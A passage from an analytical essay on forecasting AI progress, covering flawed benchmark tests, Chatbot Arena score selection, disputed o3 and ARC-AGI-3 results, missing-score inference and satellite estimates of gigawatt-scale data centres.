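Lenient tests explain part of the excess. For about 69 problems (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the best model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 problems with other flaws. A forecaster therefore can't find the ceiling just by subtracting the share of broken problems from 100%, and also needs to know which flaws make correct answers fail and which let incorrect ones pass.

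### Auditing only the failures

Lenient tests are hard to find by looking at failures, because models pass them. Suppose that a model can solve 60 of 100 problems. Ten problems, including six it can solve, have tests that reject every solution, so it loses six points. Another ten, also including six it can solve, have tests that accept any solution, so it gains four points for problems it can't solve and scores 58. An auditor who examines only the failures will repair the strict tests but miss the lenient ones, and the score will go from two points too low to four points too high, at 64.

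OpenAI selected the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems for its audit in this way, so the 59.4% found to be flawed does not apply to the other 362. Those problems may also have flaws, since some may have lenient tests and others may have strict tests that o3 passed because it knew the original fix. If the auditors' judgements are right, at least 16% of the problems in the whole benchmark are flawed.

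A random sample avoids this bias. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, audited 100 randomly chosen problems, partly with Claude, and reported that lenient tests were a leading flaw. One problem called for letting users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another problem's tests required the software to keep a bug, so a correct solution would fail.

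Such a sample can be small. If engineers checked 50 of the 362 problems, chosen at random, and found no flaws, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the 362 were flawed.

### Finding errors from response patterns

Reviewers can also use models' answers to decide which questions to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summing up a model in one total score. If the total contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

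chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A more able model then has a better chance of answering each question correctly, so models that succeed on one question should also tend to succeed on the others and have high total scores.

A wrong answer key can reverse the usual link between success on a question and a high total score. Suppose that ten strong models all find the right answer to a question and the grading program marks them wrong. Ten weak models make various mistakes, and three of their answers happen to match the faulty key. Success on this question now goes with a low total score, so reviewers should check the question.

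Truong and colleagues use three such signals. The first is a question's average correlation with the others, the second compares its links to the others with what chance would produce, and the third is its correlation with the total score. They first tried the signals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The signals found the invalid questions faster than two simpler methods, but no single signal found them all.

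They then applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts check the flagged questions. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the checked questions were flawed, compared with about 9% if GSM8K questions were picked at random. The 84% is the method's precision, and it does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

The method only works on questions that some models answer correctly and others don't. If every model fails a question, there is nothing to correlate, so the method could not have found most of FrontierMath's errors while models were scoring 5%. It can also flag sound questions. If a benchmark tests two unrelated skills, a model that is good at one may be bad at the other, so correlations between questions can be negative even if the answer key is correct.

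It also requires results for each question, not just total scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* contains these for 134 systems on all 500 problems in the benchmark. The Rasch model predicts held-out results well. Given one success and one failure among them, it assigns the success a higher probability 94% of the time.

Corrections can change rankings as well as scores. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after the benchmark was corrected for invalid questions. FrontierMath's rankings changed much less, probably because its models' scores were further apart.

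### Naming the version in a forecast question

In October 2025, Epoch expected a model to score 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. That forecast was correct for version 2, on which Fable 5 had scored 87% by 12 June. A score of 70% may have been impossible on version 1, which had errors in 43% of its problems. A forecasting question about FrontierMath that didn't specify the version would have had no clear answer.

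A question should name the benchmark version, or state that it will use whichever version is current at the deadline, because the publisher can replace the test behind a link. By November 2026, Epoch's general page for Tier 4 showed version 2. Naming a version keeps the threshold equally hard to reach, but the publisher may stop testing new models on that version, so the question also needs a rule for that case.

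If the question uses the current version, the forecaster has to allow for a correction. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold on the existing test and an 80% chance on a corrected one, and there is a 30% chance of a correction before the deadline. The forecast should be

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%.

The question should also name the tester and the setup. GPT-5.1 scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch's test but 76.3% in OpenAI's, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which attributes the gap to the software around the model. The model would have passed a 75% threshold on OpenAI's figure but not on Epoch's. Epoch also uses only 484 of the 500 problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that it substantially upgraded its own software in February 2026, so Epoch's scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

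## Chatbot Arena, o3 and ARC-AGI-3: which score gets reported

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released. The submission was openly labelled "experimental", but many users took it for the public version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Unlike the FrontierMath and SWE-bench scores, which were misleading because some of the problems were faulty, this score was sound but belonged to a model the public couldn't use.

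### Two versions of Llama 4

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

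LMArena, which runs the ranking, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores. Neowin reported that the unmodified model placed below rivals that were months old when LMArena ranked it.

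### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had been testing many unreleased variants on the Arena at once. In contests sampled from January to March 2025, they traced 27 anonymous models to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The companies saw all of their own scores, but only released models appeared in the public ranking.

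Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena to measure the advantage of reporting only the best of several scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena.

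The operators, now called Arena, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. They also said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit several variants. They calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes arrived.

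### How much the best of many overstates

If a developer tests ten equally good variants, it publishes the highest score. Each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. The chance that all ten errors fall below a given value is the chance for one error raised to the tenth power. This equals 50% when the chance for one error is 93.3%, which corresponds to a value of 1.5s. The published score is therefore more than 1.5s too high half the time, and 1.54s too high on average.

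| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 25 |

A forecaster who knows how many variants were tested can subtract the average excess. With an s of 10, a score of 1,300 that was the best of ten becomes about 1,285. If the number is unknown, the forecaster can set an upper limit on it. A forecaster confident that the developer tested no more than 50 variants would put the corrected score between 1,278 and 1,300. The limit can be rough because the average excess for n variants is at most s × √(2 ln n), which is only 3.7s even for a thousand variants.

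The s in these formulas is only the part of the error that differs between variants. If all ten variants answer the same 100 questions and those questions happen to be easy, every score rises, and choosing the highest adds nothing to this shared error.

The same arithmetic applies to the Arena dispute. The intervals for the two identical copies extend about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, s is about 11, and two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Arena was right that this is noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains 6 points on average without having a better model. Arena's own figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies an s of about 5.

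Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. For gains that large, the variants' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, far more than the voting noise in their own experiment. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

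Scores can spread widely if the variants really differ, but then much of the best variant's gain is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has one of 10, the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average variant. The shrinkage formula for noisy GDP figures gives a weight of 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, so about 27 of the 34 points are a real advantage and 7 are luck. Subtracting the full 15 points given in the table would be too much. Arena makes a version of this argument when it says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

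For a milestone forecast, a constant excess matters less than a growing one. If every developer publishes the best of ten, all scores are too high by a similar amount and the measured pace of progress is unaffected. But if developers go from testing one variant to testing 27 over two years, and s is 10 points, selection adds 20 points of apparent progress. Selection also makes scores likely to cross a threshold early. A model whose true score is one s below the threshold has a 16% chance of crossing it in a single test. With ten equally good variants, the chance that at least one crosses is 82%.

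Selecting questions that models have failed can also create false progress. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any question on a given attempt. If a benchmark keeps only the questions the model failed the first time, the model's recorded score is zero, but it would score about 30% on a second attempt without having improved.

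### What Arena changed

LMArena's September 2025 rules marked a score based on votes cast before the model's release as preliminary until enough fresh votes had arrived, though LMArena set no exact number. Fresh votes reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If 3,000 of them join the first 3,000, an excess of 11 points falls to about 5.5, and it keeps shrinking as more arrive.

New votes don't correct the Llama 4 problem, because voters would keep preferring a model customised for them. The April 2026 rules address this by requiring a developer that wants a model ranked shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

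Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Readers still can't look up n, the number of variants tested, which they would need for the correction. Arena also has a commercial interest in the matter because, according to its *FAQ*, it sells evaluations to AI developers.

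### o3: 25% or 10%

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI disclosed on the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, their agreement had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support.

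Epoch reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the 50 reserved problems. Even that test could detect only a large distortion, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

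Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found a score of about 10%. Luck can't explain the difference. If a model truly solves 10% of problems, its score on 180 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, so even the best of a thousand runs would on average be only about 7 points too high.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model, allowed more computation, or used a different set of problems, 180 instead of Epoch's 290. The problem set is probably not the whole explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the 290 include the original 180, apart from up to ten that Epoch made public, those successes alone would give o3 12 to 16%. It would have had to fail practically every added problem to score near 10%.

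The model had also changed between the December preview and its release. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its tests than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Glazer noted that OpenAI's o3 announcement already contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He didn't know exactly what the higher score meant, but suggested it might reflect extra computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts, and he was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance. Much of the apparent discrepancy comes from people remembering the higher score, since Epoch's later result is close to the lower one.

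The choice of score changes the date of a milestone. By OpenAI's figure, a model reached 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024. In Epoch's tests, no model had reached that threshold by April 2025, when the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 15 to 19%. Both sets of scores come from the uncorrected version of the benchmark. Outsiders also had little chance of judging what 25% meant because, as *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out, they couldn't see which problems a model had solved.

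### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses few actions compared with human players. It plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember from one move to the next.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private test set. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The two kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation. On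 the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features its developer designed, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

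| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Most of the 37.2-point gap between them comes from the harness, which made a difference of 35.9 points at maximum effort. Choosing "high" over "max" in the second column added the other 1.3 points, which could easily be luck, since the scores for the five highest efforts in that column hardly differ.

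OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement. Many reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had done so. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but much smaller than the mixed comparison suggests. The ratio of successes to failures grew by a factor of 20 on the Standard harness and by almost 12,000 in the mixed comparison. A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% to the mixed pair would therefore estimate a pace about three times too fast. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so a resolution rule can name the harness.

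### Selection and elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, including through the choice of prompts, tools, memory and amount of computation. Better elicitation and picking the luckiest of ten runs both raise a score. Running the same model again with the same setup can tell the two gains apart, because only the gain from elicitation remains.

Developers have good reasons to report their best setup. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work this way, and that customers can use the same settings. A test that removes this feature may therefore be a poor guide to what customers will get. ARC Prize also has good reasons to use a shared interface. It makes models from different companies comparable, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games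 under those conditions.

The o3 score is harder to defend on these grounds. The 99.9% came from an outside tester using features that customers could also use, whereas the 25% came from the developer, using a prerelease model and a setup that outsiders apparently couldn't reproduce. The 25% may still have been a true measure of what OpenAI could do in December 2024. That is the relevant figure for a forecast about the best system inside a company, but it was too early for a forecast about what the public can use.

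Elicitation can still introduce selection bias. OpenAI investigated the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's score was surprisingly low, and a developer has less reason to look for mistakes behind a high score. If developers fix only the setups that give disappointing scores, their published scores will be too high on average, even if every fix is legitimate. Auditing only the problems that models fail creates the same bias.

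Developers also differ in how much effort they put into each test. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, part of Astra's lead over Opus 5 in the headlines reflects who had tuned a harness by September.

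A fixed harness is usually the safer choice for measuring pace, but it can go out of date. If developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning, a harness that discards it will understate progress by more each year. Running a few old and new models on both harnesses would show whether the gap is growing.

### What a missing score means

When Astra launched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 score, as Willison pointed out. A reader might suspect that it had scored badly. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this suspicion is justified.

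Suppose every developer knows its model's score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Developers can stay silent but can't lie, because outsiders can check a published score. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume an average of 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so developers with scores above 25 would publish as well. The argument repeats until only developers with the lowest scores have a reason to stay silent, so readers should treat a missing score as the lowest possible one.

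This process stops early if publishing also harms the developer. Suppose the harm, perhaps from revealing something to rivals, is as bad for the developer as a 10-point drop in readers' estimate of its model's score. Developers then withhold scores under 20. Readers expect withheld scores to average 10, so publishing a 20 would raise their estimate by 10 points, which only offsets the harm.

It also stops if readers don't know whether a developer has a score. Each of ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, which is little for OpenAI but a lot for a university group. Suppose that only 500 of 1,000 developers have tested their models. The other 500 are silent because they have no score, and their models would average 50. Another 207 are silent because they scored below 41.4, and their models average 20.7. Together the silent models average 41.4, so a developer with exactly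 that score gains nothing by publishing it. Silence then lowers a reader's estimate only from 50 to 41.4. If 90% of developers have tested, the silent models' average falls to 24.

Private variants are an even harder case, because outsiders may not know they exist. Nobody could have drawn conclusions from Meta's at least 26 missing Arena scores without knowing about the tests.

A forecaster can apply the same reasoning to a gap in a trend. Suppose there is a 70% chance that scores are still rising at the old pace and a 30% chance that they have stalled. A leading developer releases a model without a score. If it had tested the model, it would have published with a probability of 90% under continued growth and 20% under a stall. The probability of a stall then depends on how likely it is that the developer ran the test:

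| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance of silence if growth continued | Chance of silence if scores stalled | Probability of a stall after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 84% | 56% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 33% |

Leaving the model out of the chart would keep the probability at 30% in both cases. That is nearly right if the developer was unlikely to run the test, but it misses a strong warning if the developer almost always runs it.

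How to interpret a missing score also depends on who decides whether to publish. A gap in METR's chart is weak evidence about the missing model, because METR doesn't test every release. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath, Epoch kept the right to publish the result whatever it was, and it published a score of 2% on the hardest tier. If a tester publishes bad results as well as good ones, a missing score from it usually means that no one has run the test.

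## Colossus 2, Abilene and three other sites: forecasting the first gigawatt data centres

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American data centres would pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. According to Epoch's figures, three had passed one gigawatt by the end of November 2026, two to four months late, and the other two were still below it. Satellite images let outsiders follow the construction but don't show everything, and Epoch later revised several of its estimates.

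### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computing hardware uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more hardware than it can cool. That is why Epoch can infer IT power from the cooling units it counts on satellite images. It has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

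IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility to IT power.

The first formula includes an overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the IT power would be about 191 megawatts, and multiplying that by Google's peak ratio of 1.2 would give a facility power of about 230 megawatts.

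When Epoch starts from the number of chips instead, it multiplies their total server power by 1.14 to allow for computing equipment other than the AI servers.

Epoch could compare its cooling model with a known capacity at two sites, including Omaha, and both estimates were nearly perfect. At sites with another reference value, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so its estimates may be less accurate at new sites. The wider range quoted earlier, a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, is a safer guide. With specifications alone, the error could be up to a factor of two, depending on how hard the operator runs the fans.

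These ranges describe the size of the equipment, not whether the chips inside are running. Satellite images can't show that, so Epoch judges it from company statements, permits and the state of the site. At Abilene, for example, neatly parked cars beside one building suggested that it was finished, while trucks and construction equipment remained beside the next. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete if the cooling and power equipment is in place.

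Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number, type or power use of chips, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, supports their argument. It cools its chips with outside air and has no large external cooling units to count, so Epoch relies on permits, chip data and construction progress for that site.

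### Testing the gigawatt claim

On 17 January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. The claimed date was only slightly earlier than Epoch's forecast of February, but that forecast probably relied heavily on information from xAI. Epoch had noted that xAI projected a construction time of just 12 months, and land clearing had begun on 28 February 2025.

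xAI advertised the site as having 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch replied that the site's cooling, which it put at about 350 megawatts, couldn't support that many at full power, even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026).

Whether a gap between a claim and an estimate is meaningful depends on the estimate's usual error. Musk did not say whether he meant IT power or facility power, so a fair test uses the reading that is easier to satisfy. One gigawatt of facility power, at the ratio of 1.4 that Epoch uses for companies like xAI, requires

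1,000 / 1.4 = 714 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch states its accuracy as a factor, so the calculation needs a logarithmic scale, on which 1.4 times too high and 1.4 times too low are equally large errors. If the errors are normally distributed on that scale, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore

ln(1.4) / 1.28 = 0.263,

and the gap between the claim and the estimate is

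ln(714 / 350) / 0.263 = 2.7 standard deviations.

An error that large in that direction should occur about 0.3% of the time. If Musk meant IT power, the gap is 4.0 standard deviations. Both calculations treat the 350 megawatts as IT power, which slightly favours Musk because some of the cooling had to serve other equipment.

The 0.3% is still too low, because a normal distribution accounts for ordinary errors but not for blunders like Epoch's mistake about the cooling equipment at Fairwater in Wisconsin. Suppose Epoch misidentifies the equipment at one site in 50, and a quarter of those mistakes make its estimate half the true value or less. Misidentification alone would then cause an error that large at 0.5% of sites, which is more often than an ordinary error of 2.7 standard deviations would occur.

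In this case, a second count made a serious mistake less likely. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site in August and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips. In September, Epoch counted 121 chillers and also estimated 200 megawatts. Eight months later, SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, disclosed that the first cluster at the site had about 110,000 chips.

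### The check was revised too

Epoch's record of the site now looks like this. The last column multiplies IT power by 1.4.

| Date | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| 30 November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |

The first four rows come from Epoch's August record of the site and the last from its overview of the largest data centres. The current record lists 239 megawatts for January, down from the 350 that Epoch announced at the time. The revision makes Musk's claim look worse, since the site would have needed three times as much IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power.

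The 350-megawatt figure measures how much heat the installed cooling equipment could remove, while the 239-megawatt figure measures the IT power of the chips that Epoch now believes were running. The January image showed an almost complete new array of coolers, which Epoch has since linked to a second cluster of chips that it dates to April. Builders install cooling before they switch on the chips it will serve, so a count of coolers tends to overstate how much is running at a fast-growing site.

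The claim would still be wrong if Epoch has dated the second cluster too late and both clusters were running on 17 January. Together they need 490 megawatts of IT power, or 686 megawatts of facility power, which is less than a gigawatt.

Colossus 2 passed 714 megawatts of IT power between 6 April and 15 June. In January, Epoch estimated that the site would reach this level in May, which falls within that window. In November, it had forecast February, which was at least one month too early and possibly four. SpaceX's figures imply about 2 kilowatts of server power per chip, so the advertised 550,000 chips would need roughly 1,240 megawatts of IT power. The site reached that level only by the end of November, ten months after the announcement.

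### A post and a share-offering filing

SpaceX disclosed its own figures as it prepared to go public. Willison (2026) quoted the first version of its registration statement on 20 May, and the company amended it on 1 June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) again refers to a gigawatt, but gives a definition and a date.

| | Musk's post | SpaceX's filing |
|---|---|---|
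| Site | Colossus 2 | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together |
| Date | 17 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Quantity | One gigawatt, type of power unspecified | About 1.0 gigawatts of "Nameplate Compute Draw" |

SpaceX defines Nameplate Compute Draw as the number of installed chips multiplied by their "all-in" power draw. The figure excludes cooling and other overhead, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption.

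Subtracting the older site's power gives a rough figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that site's IT power at 340 megawatts, or about 300 megawatts for the servers alone. If "all-in" means all the IT equipment, Colossus 2 had about 660 megawatts of IT power installed on 31 March, and 924 megawatts of facility power. If it means only the servers, the facility power was about 1,120 megawatts. The filing therefore leaves it unclear whether Colossus 2 had a gigawatt's worth of chips by the end of March. Both facility power figures are well above Epoch's 686 megawatts for early April. The most likely explanation is that SpaceX had installed chips for the next phase but wasn't running them yet.

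Legal liability seems to have made SpaceX more careful about the number, but its filing still describes it as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". A court could check a count of installed chips against invoices and inventories. It would have more trouble deciding whether a cluster of 700 or 800 megawatts is "gigawatt-scale", so liability gives a company little reason to drop the phrase.

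A company can also respond to liability by disclosing less. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. In the published version, SpaceX says only that costs were "considerably lower" than industry benchmarks. SpaceX may have doubted the figure or wanted to keep it from competitors and customers.

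The filing, as quoted by Willison, also describes a contract in which Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two sites, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. The contract is stronger evidence than a slogan because a customer that pays monthly will notice if the capacity is missing, and either party can leave with 90 days' notice. The ramp-up fits Epoch's estimate that much of Colossus 2 came into use that spring.

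Epoch used the filing to write its later record, so the record is not an independent check on the filing. SpaceX lists 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first cluster, 220 for the second and over 400 for the next phase. Multiplying the running totals of 210, 430 and 830 by 1.14 gives 239, 490 and 946, which are the figures in the record. Epoch mostly used the images to decide when each cluster had started.

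The third step needed more support than the others because SpaceX had disclosed it as a planned expansion, and a company can miss a target it set honestly. Epoch calculated that the cooling visible in June could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. Both figures are slightly below 946 megawatts but well within the usual error. They make it plausible that SpaceX completed the expansion by June, though they can't show that every chip was running.

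### Grading the five forecasts

Epoch forecast facility power but now publishes IT power, so grading its forecasts requires a ratio of facility power to IT power for each site. The table uses 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for the sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. For Abilene, Epoch settled on 147 megawatts of facility power per building and now lists 103 megawatts of IT power per building, which gives a ratio of 1.43.

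| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power needed | IT power in Epoch's record | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 833 MW | 910 MW on 23 March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 714 MW | 946 MW on 15 June | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 833 MW | 636 MW on 30 November | Still short after 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 833 MW | 676 MW on 30 November | Still short after 6 months |
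| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 701 MW | 824 MW on 1 November | 4 months |

In November 2025, Epoch called the Atlanta site Microsoft Fayetteville. Slippage is the number of calendar months from the forecast date to the first date on which the recorded power reaches the threshold. Epoch warns that a site may have crossed the threshold earlier, since new images and documents arrive only occasionally.

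Two of the three successes depend on the ratio of facility power to IT power. New Carlisle's 910 megawatts of IT power amount to a gigawatt of facility power only if the ratio is at least 1.10, and a site that cools with outside air may need less overhead than most. At a ratio of 1.05, it would have crossed in October, when its IT power rises to 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and the slippage would be nine months instead of two. Abilene would fall just short at a ratio of 1.2, with 989 megawatts of facility power. Colossus 2 crosses in June at any ratio from 1.2 to 1.4, and the two sites still below a gigawatt stay below it across that range.

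The ratio also affects which site reached a gigawatt first. With a ratio of 1.2, New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of facility power in March, before the date Epoch records for Colossus 2. SpaceX's claim to be first could still be true, because it is about a single "coherent" training cluster, and a site can have a gigawatt of capacity without running it as one cluster.

A site that Epoch records as below a gigawatt may in fact have passed it. If Epoch's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and assuming the ratio is right, Prometheus has about a 21% chance of having already passed a gigawatt and Fairwater Atlanta about a 15% chance. By the same calculation, there was only a 63% chance that New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt when Epoch first recorded it as having done so in March.

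The three sites that have reached a gigawatt were late by an average of 3.3 months, but this leaves out the two sites with the longest delays. Including their delays so far raises the average to 4.8 months, which is still too low because those delays are growing. The median is safer because it will be four months whenever the last two sites reach a gigawatt. Both are already more than four months late, and the other three were two to four months late.

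To estimate an average from unfinished delays, a forecaster can assume that a late site is equally likely to finish in any given month. The estimate is then the total delay so far divided by the number of sites that have finished:

(2 + 4 + 8 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 8 months.

With three finished sites, this estimate is very rough, but it shows how much the 3.3 months leaves out.

The errors look larger as a proportion of the forecast wait. Epoch made the forecasts in November 2025, so it expected waits of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 months. New Carlisle took 4 months instead of 2, Colossus 2 took 7 instead of 3 and Abilene took 12 instead of 8. The other two had already taken more than 12. The median site took a little over twice as long as forecast. Five sites are too few to show whether delays elsewhere grow with the length of the forecast, and a count of delays across the whole industry is better evidence.

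Fairwater Atlanta may not belong in a list of delays. Epoch described it as a "borderline" gigawatt site when it made the forecast. For a site that close to the threshold, a small error in the capacity estimate can mean that it never reaches one gigawatt, even if the builder finishes on schedule. In that case, a slippage of eight months would not reflect the pace of construction.

### Revision and progress at Abilene

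Abilene is a campus of eight similar buildings in Texas, built by the infrastructure company Crusoe. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Because the buildings are alike, most of the uncertainty is about how many are running.

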